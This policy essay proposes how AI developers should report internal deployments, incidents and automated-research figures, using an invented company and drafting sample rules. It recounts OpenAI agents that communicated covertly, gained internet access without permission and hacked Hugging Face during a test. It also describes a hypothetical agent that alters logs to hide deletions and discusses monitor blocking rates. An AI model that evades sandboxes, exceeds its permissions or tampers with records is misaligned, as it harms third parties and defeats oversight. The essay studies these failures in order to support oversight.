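A sensible compromise would be for Larkfield to record the deployment's basic fields before widespread use begins, then submit the safety case within 14 days. Larkfield would have to know the model version, safeguards and permissions before starting the system anyway, so recording them by then should not be much of a rush. The safety case could include what staff had learned from using the system.

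### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers. OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

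OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) traces the problem to May, when agents in training runs found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet without permission. One internal team saw signs of both in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' communication or understand its importance, and the company restarted its hacking tests after repairs. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

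A report tied to a model's release would have left out the model most responsible, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 and never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but a system card covering only the public version would have described the model with its normal safeguards in place.

The training run is a better unit for reporting the signs seen in May, because the unauthorized communication first appeared during training. But an entry filed before the run could not have included it, and an entry limited to dates and compute would have had no field for it. A company report could have described the full sequence of events, but only if someone had connected what the team saw in May with the security incident in July.

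Before the break-in, a deployment entry could have described the dangerous combination of capable models, a hacking test and no production filters, but only if a test counts as a deployment. The IAPS guide includes safety testing in internal use. Charnock and colleagues use a definition that covers models carrying out privileged tasks, which arguably excludes a model taking a test. A regulator should state that a test counts whenever the model can run commands on the developer's systems.

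Even then, the entry could have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI designed the test environment without direct internet access, so an honest entry in June might have said that the agents had none, even though they had already obtained it. The permissions field should have two parts, one for the access the developer intends and one for any further access it has seen the agents obtain. The second part would have revealed the unauthorized access in this case if the team that noticed it had recorded it there.

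### What an incident report has to name

The first reports of an incident may come from people who cannot identify the deployment. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). A regulator needs to be able to accept a victim's report without a deployment number and add the number later.

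The developer's own descriptions can change too. OpenAI first called the unnamed system a "pre-release model". A week later it said the model was an internal research prototype, and in August it named it Internal Model 1. Each description may have been reasonable at the time, but someone counting incidents by model could have listed it as two or three different systems. A permanent number, assigned when the deployment starts, would prevent this.

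An incident report should name at least:

- the deployment number and the exact version of each model involved;
- the safeguards that were on and off at the time;
- the access that the developer gave the agents, and any further access they obtained;
- the task, and the team that set it;
- the dates when the behaviour began, when anyone at the company first saw it and when the company understood it;
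- other deployments that share the same weights or computer systems;
- any of these that the developer does not know yet.

The three dates need separate fields because a single "date of incident" could omit most of the history. For the Hugging Face incident, the dates would be in May, late May and 20 July. The period an investigator examines also matters. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period included the main intrusion but not the late-May warning or the agents' further activity on OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

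Developers that cannot establish all this in time can report it in stages. A developer with an up-to-date list of deployments can look up the number, safeguards and intended permissions within hours, submit those first and explain the causes later. Explaining the causes can take longer. OpenAI, for example, took 36 days between its first disclosure and its full technical report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis of causes will lead to premature and unreliable reports.

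The Forum also wants precise definitions of a reportable incident, with near-misses and other early signs reported mainly through voluntary channels. It worries that too many reports would bury the serious ones. Its members include OpenAI and other large developers, which would benefit from lighter duties, but the concern is fair. Maheshwari and colleagues want a deliberately low threshold for mentioning worrying behaviour in the regular reports on internal use. These positions are compatible if minor events go into the deployment's next regular entry and only serious ones require an urgent incident report.

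The late-May warning shows where to draw that line. On the New York schedule, an entry for the second quarter would have been due by 30 July, after the break-in. An update within 14 days would have reached the regulator by about the middle of June, but OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognize that they had something to report. Asking them whether the safety case was still valid might not have prompted a report, because the wider significance was not yet clear. They could more easily have answered the factual question of whether any agent had obtained access that was not on its list of permissions, so a yes to that question should start the 14 days.

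With these fields, Larkfield would name deployment D-3 in its report on the altered log and list the public chat service and public agent as sharing D-3's weights. The regulator could then ask whether the public agent also hides its mistakes. That agent cannot edit Larkfield's log, but it could tell a customer that a deleted file had never existed.

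## Reporting by team or by company

Suppose a researcher quits Larkfield, takes a copy of its unpublished training methods and sells it to a competitor. A regulator that received reports only on models, training runs and deployments would not learn of the theft, because the theft changes none of these. It would need a report on the company, or on the team that the methods leaked from.

### Risks that belong to no single model

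Ball and Ramakrishnan give stolen algorithms as an example of a risk that rules about models would not cover. A developer might also fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent this.

Other risks come from interactions between models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose most powerful agent has no secret data about biological weapons, while a much weaker model has some. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the agent could become dangerous if it could query the weaker model. A misaligned model could also spread its faults if the developer used it to train other models or to watch for intruders.

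Their second argument is that companies change more slowly than models. Regulators approve individual drugs because a manufacturer can rarely make a drug riskier after it ships. They supervise banks as institutions because a bank that fails at its own procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is more like banking, and that legislators can keep track of the five to ten US companies at the frontier more easily than they can keep track of those companies' models.

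Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development (R&D) in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and would keep some rules about models and uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also answer two objections. One is that companies could avoid the trigger by splitting themselves up. Suppose Larkfield spends $1.2 billion a year on AI R&D: $900 million on compute, $250 million on staff and $50 million on everything else (all invented figures). If one subsidiary paid for the compute and another paid for the rest, neither would reach $1 billion. They reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as banking's tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

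They worry more about the other objection, which is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer for those developers, but argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules.

Brundage's *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* similarly argues for looking at organizations. How quickly a company patches its software, or whether staff can open work accounts on personal phones, affects how easily someone could steal any of its models. Context also matters, because a stream of requests to find flaws in open-source code might come from its maintainers or from a government agency planning an attack, and it takes a team of investigators to tell which.

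Brundage also describes a "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. If a developer might be showing inspectors a different system from the one it uses, more thorough testing of the system they are shown won't help. Inspectors have to look at the organization, for example by asking whether managers pressed engineers to cut corners.

Some of his evidence on the pace of change is out of date. He wrote that no leading developer had publicly updated its safety policy more than four times, while each had launched more than four systems. But Anthropic published version 3.2 of its policy on 29 April 2026, and version 3.4 took effect ten weeks later. Companies can also change abruptly, as xAI did when SpaceX bought it. An auditor would need to know which version of the policy was in force, and who owned the company, on a given date.

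### From coverage to the contents of a report

These arguments are mainly about which developers a law should cover and where regulators should look. They support company-level reports on theft, insiders and governance, which have no other natural unit of reporting. A company report could also describe a danger that comes from two models working together, but only if it named both models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest how company-level disclosure might work. At regular intervals, a developer would report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had tested for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. These requirements would apply whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new system, so the law would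 not need to define a new model.

A company-level rule works well for deciding when a report is due, but the definition of a model still matters to whoever reads the report. If Larkfield disclosed that "one of our agents" could now break into a protected network, the regulator would ask which one and whether the public could use it. Larkfield would have to name a version and a deployment. The advantage of the company-level rule is that Larkfield could not avoid reporting by disputing where one model ends, because the dispute would affect only how clear the report was.

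Brundage accepts a similar limit. He wants outside reviewers to focus on whether a company follows its own policies, but doubts they can tell whether it does without examining some of its systems in detail.

### Company-wide risk reports

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that each developer publish a report on the catastrophic risk it poses now and in the near future. The report would cover how well the company has kept its safety commitments, what has gone wrong, what employees think about the risks, and which dangers the company lacks the evidence to rule out. The report would not have to estimate the total risk.

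The risk report differs from the safety case that Maheshwari and colleagues request for internal systems. Redwood Research worries that a safety case requires researchers to argue that a model is safe, when the company probably would not stop if they failed to show it. Its post gives the main counterargument, that developers should bear the burden of proof. If evidence is scarce, a risk report might conclude that there is no compelling sign of danger, and readers could take that as permission to continue. Redwood Research agrees about the burden of proof but expects companies to write poor safety cases. It would let a developer include a safety case in the risk report, where outside reviewers could criticize it.

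Those reviewers would see the unredacted report and state publicly whether the company had removed important evidence. The full process would be expensive, so Redwood Research suggests that companies start with pilots. It is sympathetic to requiring the full process once AI speeds up algorithmic progress to about 1.5 times the rate without AI, or can do some entry-level technical jobs.

#### Anthropic's reports

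Anthropic's first risk report, a pilot in 2025, was still largely about one model. Anthropic used evidence from Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which the findings would also apply to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the report excluded them from the start.

Anthropic has committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy has separate rules for the reports' scope, timing, contents, redactions and external review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers has required the trust's approval.

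The February 2026 report describes eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include sabotage of Anthropic's own safety research, poisoned training data and a model running secretly inside the company. Two of the eight involve sabotage outside Anthropic, at other AI developers or in governments that use the models. Anthropic also lists changes to its safeguards since the previous report, which it would have no particular reason to include in a system card for a new model.

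In addition to its regularly scheduled report, Anthropic wrote a risk report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. It covers the first six of these dangers but has no section on other developers or governments. A regulator with both documents could see what Anthropic thought this model added to the company's risk.

The 186-page August 2026 report describes Anthropic as of 15 July. It includes a system called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and has no plans to release. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

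The report also disclosed a gap in the filters meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

The fault was in one route to the models, so a system card could have described the filters accurately without revealing it. An entry for each deployment would have revealed it if Anthropic had counted the feedback platforms as a deployment and checked whether the filters were on. The company-wide report did eventually reveal the fault, but the February report had come out before the fault was fixed.

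In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He adds that this holds only if Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February report, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the section did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there.

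Sixteen people are too few to settle the question. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had agreed, as many as 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A company report that combines many kinds of evidence should state which evidence each conclusion depends on, or readers may give a small survey the same weight as a thorough test.

### Fourteen measures of automated AI research

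Risk reports describe the automation of AI research mostly in words. Chan and colleagues propose 14 numerical measures and rate each for feasibility (how easily a company could collect it) and sensitivity (how much disclosing it could harm the company). They don't assign units of reporting, so the units in the table are a judgment based on what each measure describes.

| Measure | Most natural unit | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
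| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on tests of AI research skill | Model | High | Low |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Model | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misalignment | Model | High | Low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Deployment | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Deployment | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
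| Lists of actions AI may take, and the approval needed | Deployment | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Team | High | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Team | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Team | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Headcount and spread of researchers' performance | Company, split by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
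| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Company | Low to moderate | High |
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given test score | Company | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Division of compute among activities | Company | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending (capital share) | Company | High | Moderate |

Developers already run many of the model tests and often publish the results. For confidential reports to governments, however, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the division of compute and the capital share. None of these describes a model alone, and three of the four are most naturally reported for a whole company. A regulator that received only system cards would probably miss most of what Chan and colleagues think governments need.

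The capital share is the easiest of the four to collect, because companies already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes. The formula is:

*capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100*

Larkfield's share is $900 million out of $1.2 billion, or 75%. The share would rise to 84% if AI let Larkfield halve its staff costs to $125 million, or if Larkfield kept all its staff and spent another $640 million on training. Regulators could use headcount to tell the two cases apart, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together.

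Measures are harder to read together if they use different units of reporting. Chan and colleagues would be concerned if a company used AI more in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, while defects in AI-generated work were also rising. If Larkfield reported the decisions for the whole company and the defects by team, the regulator could not tell whether the decisions relied on work from the team with the most defects. Larkfield would need to name the team whose analysis it used for each decision.

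Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that none of these measures has a defined level at which automation becomes too risky. They also call the measures lagging proxies, and Chan and colleagues agree that many would reveal automation only after it had happened. A regulator could still learn from the trend before anyone agreed on a limit, if each developer kept its definitions the same across reports.

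### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how far AI had taken over their own research. Anthropic's main figure is the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On a scale from the research group Epoch AI, AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and collaborating includes doing large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

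OpenAI published different measures. Bodkin and colleagues list researchers' productivity, the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents, and how often agents succeeded or needed human help on tasks of different lengths.

The two companies can therefore count the same event in opposite ways. Suppose a researcher corrects an agent once during a six-hour task. Anthropic's definition of "leads" lets a person correct the agent, so the task could raise its 26% share. OpenAI could record the same task as one that needed intervention. If Anthropic's share rose while OpenAI's intervention rate stayed high, that would not show that Anthropic had automated more than OpenAI.

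The share also depends on how a company divides and weights its work. Suppose Larkfield's AI leads 60 one-hour jobs and its staff lead 40 ten-hour jobs. AI would then lead 60% of the jobs but only 13% of the hours. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and a company that keeps records differently might get a different result from similar work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic itself warns of the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

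Figures from one company can be hard to reconcile too. Webull reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a large majority of its new production code, but that it did not think AI had doubled the speed of its research. These claims are compatible, partly because code is only one part of research. Also, if AI led 26% of the work, measured by time, and did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

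#### Agents and safety compute

In August, Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at any one time on its most-used internal platform. It analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, and its monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

Like Larkfield's combined rate, these totals don't show whether the blocked decisions were spread evenly across teams or came from a few. A blocked decision is also different from an unauthorized action, because the monitor may stop harmless decisions and miss harmful ones.

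Anthropic also reported that, during one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute and about 12% of the compute for R&D done mainly by AI. The company called these estimates conservative and noted that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. Ghaffary's news article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives 6 to 12% as a share of computing resources, which would include more than R&D compute, and describes the work as safety monitoring, which would be only part of safety work.

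The choice of base can change a reported share more than any real difference between companies. In an invented division of Larkfield's compute, safety research uses 5% of the total. Leaving out public products raises the share to 11%, and counting evaluation as safety work raises it to 18%. Larkfield could publish any of these as its "safety share", so a rule requiring that figure would have to define what counts as safety work and what counts toward the total.

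Bodkin and colleagues add that neither company proposed a level at which its figures would lead it to limit automation, or measured whether staff understand the work they approve. A person who approves an agent's code without reading it would not add to the intervention rate.

### What the team shows, and its problems

Team figures can show whether safety research is keeping up with research that makes AI more capable. Chan and colleagues recommend asking staff how much AI speeds up each kind of task, then comparing safety teams with others. They warn that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure.

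Suppose, again with invented figures, that Larkfield has 40 safety researchers and 160 capabilities researchers, and that AI tools raise their output by 10% and 60% respectively. The safety team now does the work of 44 people and the capabilities team the work of 256. Safety's share of the total has fallen from 20% to 15%, though Larkfield hasn't moved or dismissed anyone. Larkfield would need about 18 more safety researchers to restore the old share. A company-wide report would show the same headcount and an average gain of 50%, which readers might take as good news for both teams.

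The result depends on self-reported gains, which people may exaggerate while a tool is new and overlook once they are used to it. A regulator should look at what the safety team has finished if the gap is as large as Larkfield's, but ignore a difference of a few points.

Companies also reorganize their teams. If Larkfield moved 12 engineers who build monitoring software from infrastructure into safety, its safety headcount would rise from 40 to 52 without any new safety work. The move might make sense for management reasons, but it could also hide a worrying trend just before a report. Unlike a trading desk, an AI team may have no separate limits and books that an examiner can check.

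One solution is to record pieces of work and add them up by team afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues use the term "contribution" for a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training method, that a person or team is accountable for, however much of it AI did. A contribution can include hundreds of agent runs. If Larkfield recorded who was accountable for each contribution, it could calculate figures for both the old teams and the new ones. It would still need a rule for work that serves two purposes, such as an experiment that makes an agent both safer and more useful.

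Sharing compute creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the safety and product teams both use one large test run. If each reports all of the compute, the team figures will add up to more than Larkfield's total. If they divide it equally, the safety team's figure will fall when a third team joins, even though its own work hasn't changed. Larkfield could avoid both problems by listing shared runs on a separate line, with the teams that used them.

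#### Small teams and individuals

Figures for a small team can reveal information about individual members. Chan and colleagues suggest salaries as one possible proxy for researchers' performance. If a five-person team's average salary rose from $600,000 to $650,000 when a sixth person joined, and nobody else's salary changed, anyone who saw both averages could work out that the newcomer earned $900,000.

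Incident figures can identify people too. If only two members of a team can give agents access to servers, an entry that lists that access as the cause of a deletion nearly identifies them. They might then hesitate to report the next incident. Time-tracking software, which Chan and colleagues propose for measuring how researchers divide their days, raises further privacy concerns.

Regulators could set a minimum team size, such as ten people, and combine smaller teams. But that could hide Larkfield's evaluation team, just as the 10% test for compute would. It would be better for Larkfield to report the team's tasks, compute and incidents separately, and combine only its personal data, such as salaries and hours, with that of other teams.

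### Developers inside larger groups

A rule that requires reporting by company has to define which businesses count as part of the company. Google DeepMind belongs to a business that also runs a search engine and sells phones, and SpaceX builds rockets as well as AI models. Anthropic's business is mostly AI, so its company-wide figures would reflect AI work more closely than Google's or SpaceX's would.

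Bodkin and colleagues report that, according to the developers, AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google's figure covers the whole company, so it presumably includes a lot of code for search, maps and phones. A regulator interested in AI research would need the share for the people who build Google's models, which could be much higher or lower.

Leaving out the rest of the group would create other gaps. One subsidiary might train the model, a second own the data centres and a third use the model's agents. If only the first had to report, it could truthfully say it knew of no unauthorized actions. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend their approach to cover closely related companies, but their sample trigger refers only to "an individual or entity". A legislator who copied it should add affiliates under common control.

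The legal entity whose managers decide what to train and when to release it should probably file the report, since those managers can answer questions. The parent company should be responsible for making the other subsidiaries provide their data. The report should cover everyone in the group who trains, stores, runs or uses the models, but include only the spending, staff and code devoted to AI work. SpaceX would then not have to report on its rocket engineers unless they used an unreleased model.

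Suppose Larkfield belonged to a group with 50,000 employees and gave all of them an unreleased agent. California and New York require a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to a third party, but it is unclear whether a sister company counts as one. If it doesn't, the agent could have more users than many public products and still count as internal. A rule could cover this case by counting sister companies as third parties, or by requiring the same information once more than a set number of people use a model internally.

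Ownership can also change partway through a reporting period, as it did when SpaceX bought xAI. If each owner reported only on its own part of the period, an incident that began before the sale and was discovered afterwards might appear in neither report. The buyer should therefore report on the whole period and keep the seller's model and deployment numbers.

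## Drafting a rule with several units and checking the reports

A regulator can combine several units without asking for everything in each of them. In the draft below, Larkfield reports on the whole company each quarter, describes safeguards and permissions in an entry for each deployment, and keeps test results in a record for each model version. It gives figures by team only where they could change a decision, and the raw logs stay at the company unless an inspector asks for them. Suppose a regulator published this invented rule on 1 July 2026:

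1. *Company report.* Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, Larkfield submits one report for itself and its affiliates. It lists all deployments and stored models, describes any theft or insider incident, and gives total agent tasks, total unauthorized actions, and the compute for evaluation and for safety research.
2. *Deployment entry.* Before anyone uses a deployment, Larkfield records its model version, safeguards, tools, permissions and users. A safety case follows within 14 days. Larkfield also has 14 days to update the entry if agents obtain access that is not on the list. Each quarter it adds the numbers of tasks and unauthorized actions.
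3. *Version record.* Before a version's first use, inside or outside the company, Larkfield records its parent version, total training compute and test results.
4. *Team split.* If a deployment's agents can change shared servers, monitoring records or model weights, Larkfield divides the quarterly counts by team. An action counts toward the team that set the task, and Larkfield also names any team whose files or servers the action affected.
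5. *Definition.* An unauthorized action is one that an agent completed without permission from its written instructions or from a responsible member of staff. Larkfield reports blocked attempts separately.
6. *Logs.* Larkfield keeps a log of every action by its internal agents for a year, and all logs connected with an incident for five years, in a copy that no agent can edit.
7. *Start date.* The new fields apply to activity from 1 January 2027, and existing deployments need an entry by then. Larkfield does not have to rebuild earlier figures, but it may not delete existing logs once the regulator has published the rule.

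Only the internal agents (D-3) need a team split, because the public products can't reach Larkfield's servers. Each quarter Larkfield would submit one company report, three deployment entries and two rows of team figures. That is 24 items a year, plus version records for the base model and the agent version. If ten developers each sent 24 items and each item took an hour to read, one official could read them all in about six weeks.

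### Identifiers that link the records

When Larkfield discovers on 1 March 2027 that an agent has deleted files and altered the log, its incident report needs to link only to deployment D-3. The entry for D-3 lists the version, Agent 1.0, and the version record lists the base model and the company. An official can also start from Agent 1.0 and find the public products that use the same weights.

Larkfield should assign the incident a number and put it on every form it sends. California, New York and Illinois would then each hold a report with the same incident number, and a researcher who saw the numbers would count the incident once. To identify the company, the regulator can reuse the Legal Entity Identifier from finance. The form also has to let a company list several deployments, since more than one OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

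Product names and codenames are poor substitutes for numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR assessment that refers to unreleased Anthropic models as Model 2, Model 3, Model 4 and Unreleased 2022. METR said that Anthropic had supplied these names and that METR understood the models had different codenames inside the company. An inspector who found an internal codename in a log could not match it to METR's report without Anthropic's help.

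A hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file, can show which weights a version number refers to. Changing even one weight changes the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from it. Larkfield would put the hash in the version record, and an inspector could recalculate it from the weights running in D-3. A mismatch might be harmless, because storing the same weights in a more compact number format also changes the hash. One version record may therefore need several hashes.

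Deployments change more often than weights do, so each entry also needs dated revisions. After the incident, Larkfield makes the log read-only and records the change as revision 2 of D-3, while the incident report stays attached to revision 1. Without the revisions, someone reading the entry a year later would see a read-only log and not understand how an agent had altered it.

### Why new fields start on a future date

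If the rule asked for team figures for 2026, Larkfield would need about 3,000 hours to rebuild them. With six months' notice, its engineers can add a team tag to the software that starts the agents, so that every task from 1 January carries it. The rule could require fields that Larkfield already records, such as the model version, sooner.

The drawback is that the regulator has nothing to compare the first quarter's figures with. If the infrastructure team's rate doubled in the second quarter, as in the earlier example, the regulator would see this only when the second report arrived at the end of July.

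A notice period also gives a company time to reorganize before reporting starts. The regulator could ask for a list of teams and deployments on the day it publishes the rule, which takes little work, and check the first report against that list. The ban on deleting old logs serves a similar purpose. Larkfield doesn't have to turn them into statistics, but an investigator could read them after a serious incident.

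### A permanent team split or an occasional one

A cheaper version of the rule would require team figures only in quarters when a deployment's overall rate of unauthorized actions rises. The table compares the two designs, using the invented estimates of hours and cost from earlier. It assumes no work overlaps and leaves out log storage and the version records, which mostly reuse existing test results.

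| | Split only when the overall rate rises | Permanent split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-year hours | 2,340, plus 200 for each quarter with a split | 3,140 |
| First-year cost | $468,000, plus $40,000 for each quarter with a split | $628,000 |
| Hours in each later year | 640, plus 200 for each quarter with a split | 1,440 |
| Reveals the infrastructure team's doubled rate? | No | Yes |

The occasional split misses the doubling because the rate for D-3 as a whole fell from 5.9 to 4.4 per 100,000. It also saves at most 800 hours in the first year. Larkfield can't divide a quarter's figures by team unless it tagged the tasks as they ran, so it needs the 1,500 hours of set-up under either design.

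Larkfield could also keep the overall rate from rising without making any agent safer. If the infrastructure team had kept running 100,000 tasks a quarter while its rate doubled, the research team could have kept the combined rate at 5.9 by increasing its own tasks from 900,000 to about 1.9 million. Agents can easily run short, safe tasks in huge numbers, so this could happen even unintentionally.

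Whether the permanent split is worth the extra $160,000 depends on how often faults don't show up in the overall rate. In the earlier calculation, team figures that revealed six faults out of ten were worth $420,000 a year. The permanent split would therefore pay for itself if the occasional split missed more than 38% of the faults that team figures could reveal. That threshold would be lower if the overall rate rose in some quarters. Nobody yet has the data to estimate what share the occasional split would miss. A regulator could start with the permanent split and, after two years, count the faults that the occasional split would have missed.

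Larkfield might be able to avoid the team split by changing its agents' permissions. If the research team's agents don't need to change servers, Larkfield could remove that permission and run two internal deployments, one for each team. The deployment entries would then separate the teams, and the research agents could no longer delete files on the infrastructure team's servers.

### Keeping the logs and checking a sample

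Nobody knows in advance which logs will matter. An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, nearly two months before OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By then, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost those from late May. Keeping logs for a year also lets an annual inspection cover every quarter, and five years matches the period for which SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text of documents they redact.

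Storage should be affordable. If each agent decision takes 10 kilobytes to log, a billion decisions, roughly the number Anthropic analysed in August 2026, would take up 10 terabytes, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Privacy is a bigger problem because a public agent's log can contain customers' files, so the draft requires full logs only for internal agents.

A retention rule also needs a penalty, or a company with something to hide could delete the evidence and accept the criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes penalties for failing to keep required records and for knowingly making false statements. Its blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would protect developers that find and correct their own errors in good faith, and would never penalize a developer just for making a truthful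 disclosure.

Larkfield could send the regulator a hash of each hour's log. If an agent or an employee later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the hash. The hash would not reveal changes made before Larkfield calculated it, or actions that the software never recorded.

Inspectors can then check how a random sample of tasks was classified. Suppose the infrastructure team took 100 unauthorized actions in the second quarter but labelled 50 of them as authorized. About one in 1,000 of its 50,000 tasks would contain a mislabelled action. An inspector who read 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes a task, that would take 250 hours. The inspector could save time by starting with tasks that touched shared servers, but should also choose some at random and should never let Larkfield choose the sample.

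AI could do some of the reading, but early experience is discouraging. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

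### One question, five answers

A 2026 experiment with company accounts shows how a regulator can get inconsistent answers from accurate data. Björn Fastabend works at BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, where he runs the unit that collects reports in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard tag to each figure. In his own time, he built a tool that downloaded three years of SEC filings from 100 large companies and used a language model to answer questions about them. In *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Fastabend, 2026), he reports asking the tool five times whether any companies had increased their revenue in 2024 while their net income fell, and getting five different answers.

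Fastabend suspected that the model had made up figures, but the values he checked were all in the database. The SEC's list of tags has 80 concepts related to revenue, and the model chose among them differently each time. He added a layer of code that picks the most suitable concept for a question, and the answers became consistent. He doesn't claim they are correct, because he has no background in finance and could not check them.

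Larkfield's regulator could have the same problem even with far fewer fields. Someone who asked how often the public agent "acted without authorization" could get 5.9 per 100,000 tasks if attempts blocked by the filters were counted, or 0.3 if they were not, even though the records were accurate. The draft rule therefore counts completed actions and blocked attempts separately. Officials who use AI to search the reports should have it name the field behind each figure, then recalculate the important figures with ordinary software. Fastabend similarly recommends using AI to look for anomalies and conventional tools to confirm them.

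A tool can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it always chooses blocked attempts when the question is about completed actions.

### Signs of manipulation

A company can follow the wording of a rule and still hide what the regulator wants to know. Most ways of doing this leave evidence in the reports.

| What goes wrong | Sign in the reports | What the regulator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
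| A company splits a unit to stay under a threshold | Two entries with the same version, safeguards and permissions, each just below the threshold | Add the linked entries together before applying the threshold |
| A company merges a risky unit into a safer one | One entry disappears, and another gains about the same number of tasks | Require figures for both the old and new units for a year |
| A company renames a team | One team's figures stop and another's begin in the same quarter | Compare the staff and accounts behind the two names |
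| A company picks its least worrying deployment to represent a group | Incidents keep coming from other deployments in the group | Choose one of the others at random for a full entry |
| A company narrows its definition | Reported actions fall, but alerts from its monitoring do not | Reclassify a random sample of tasks |
| Companies use different definitions | Similar deployments have very different rates | Ask every company to classify the same test cases |

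Suppose the regulator required an outside review of any deployment with more than 250 users. Larkfield's internal agents have 400 users, so Larkfield could avoid the review by splitting them into two deployments of 200 users each. Both entries would still list Agent 1.0 with the same tools and permissions, which should prompt the regulator to add the user counts together.

For the last row of the table, the regulator could write 100 short descriptions of agent behaviour and ask every developer which ones it would count as unauthorized. If Larkfield counted 30 and a competitor counted 12, a large difference between their reported rates might come from their definitions. Their staff could do the exercise in a day, and the regulator could discuss the disputed cases with both companies before changing the rule.

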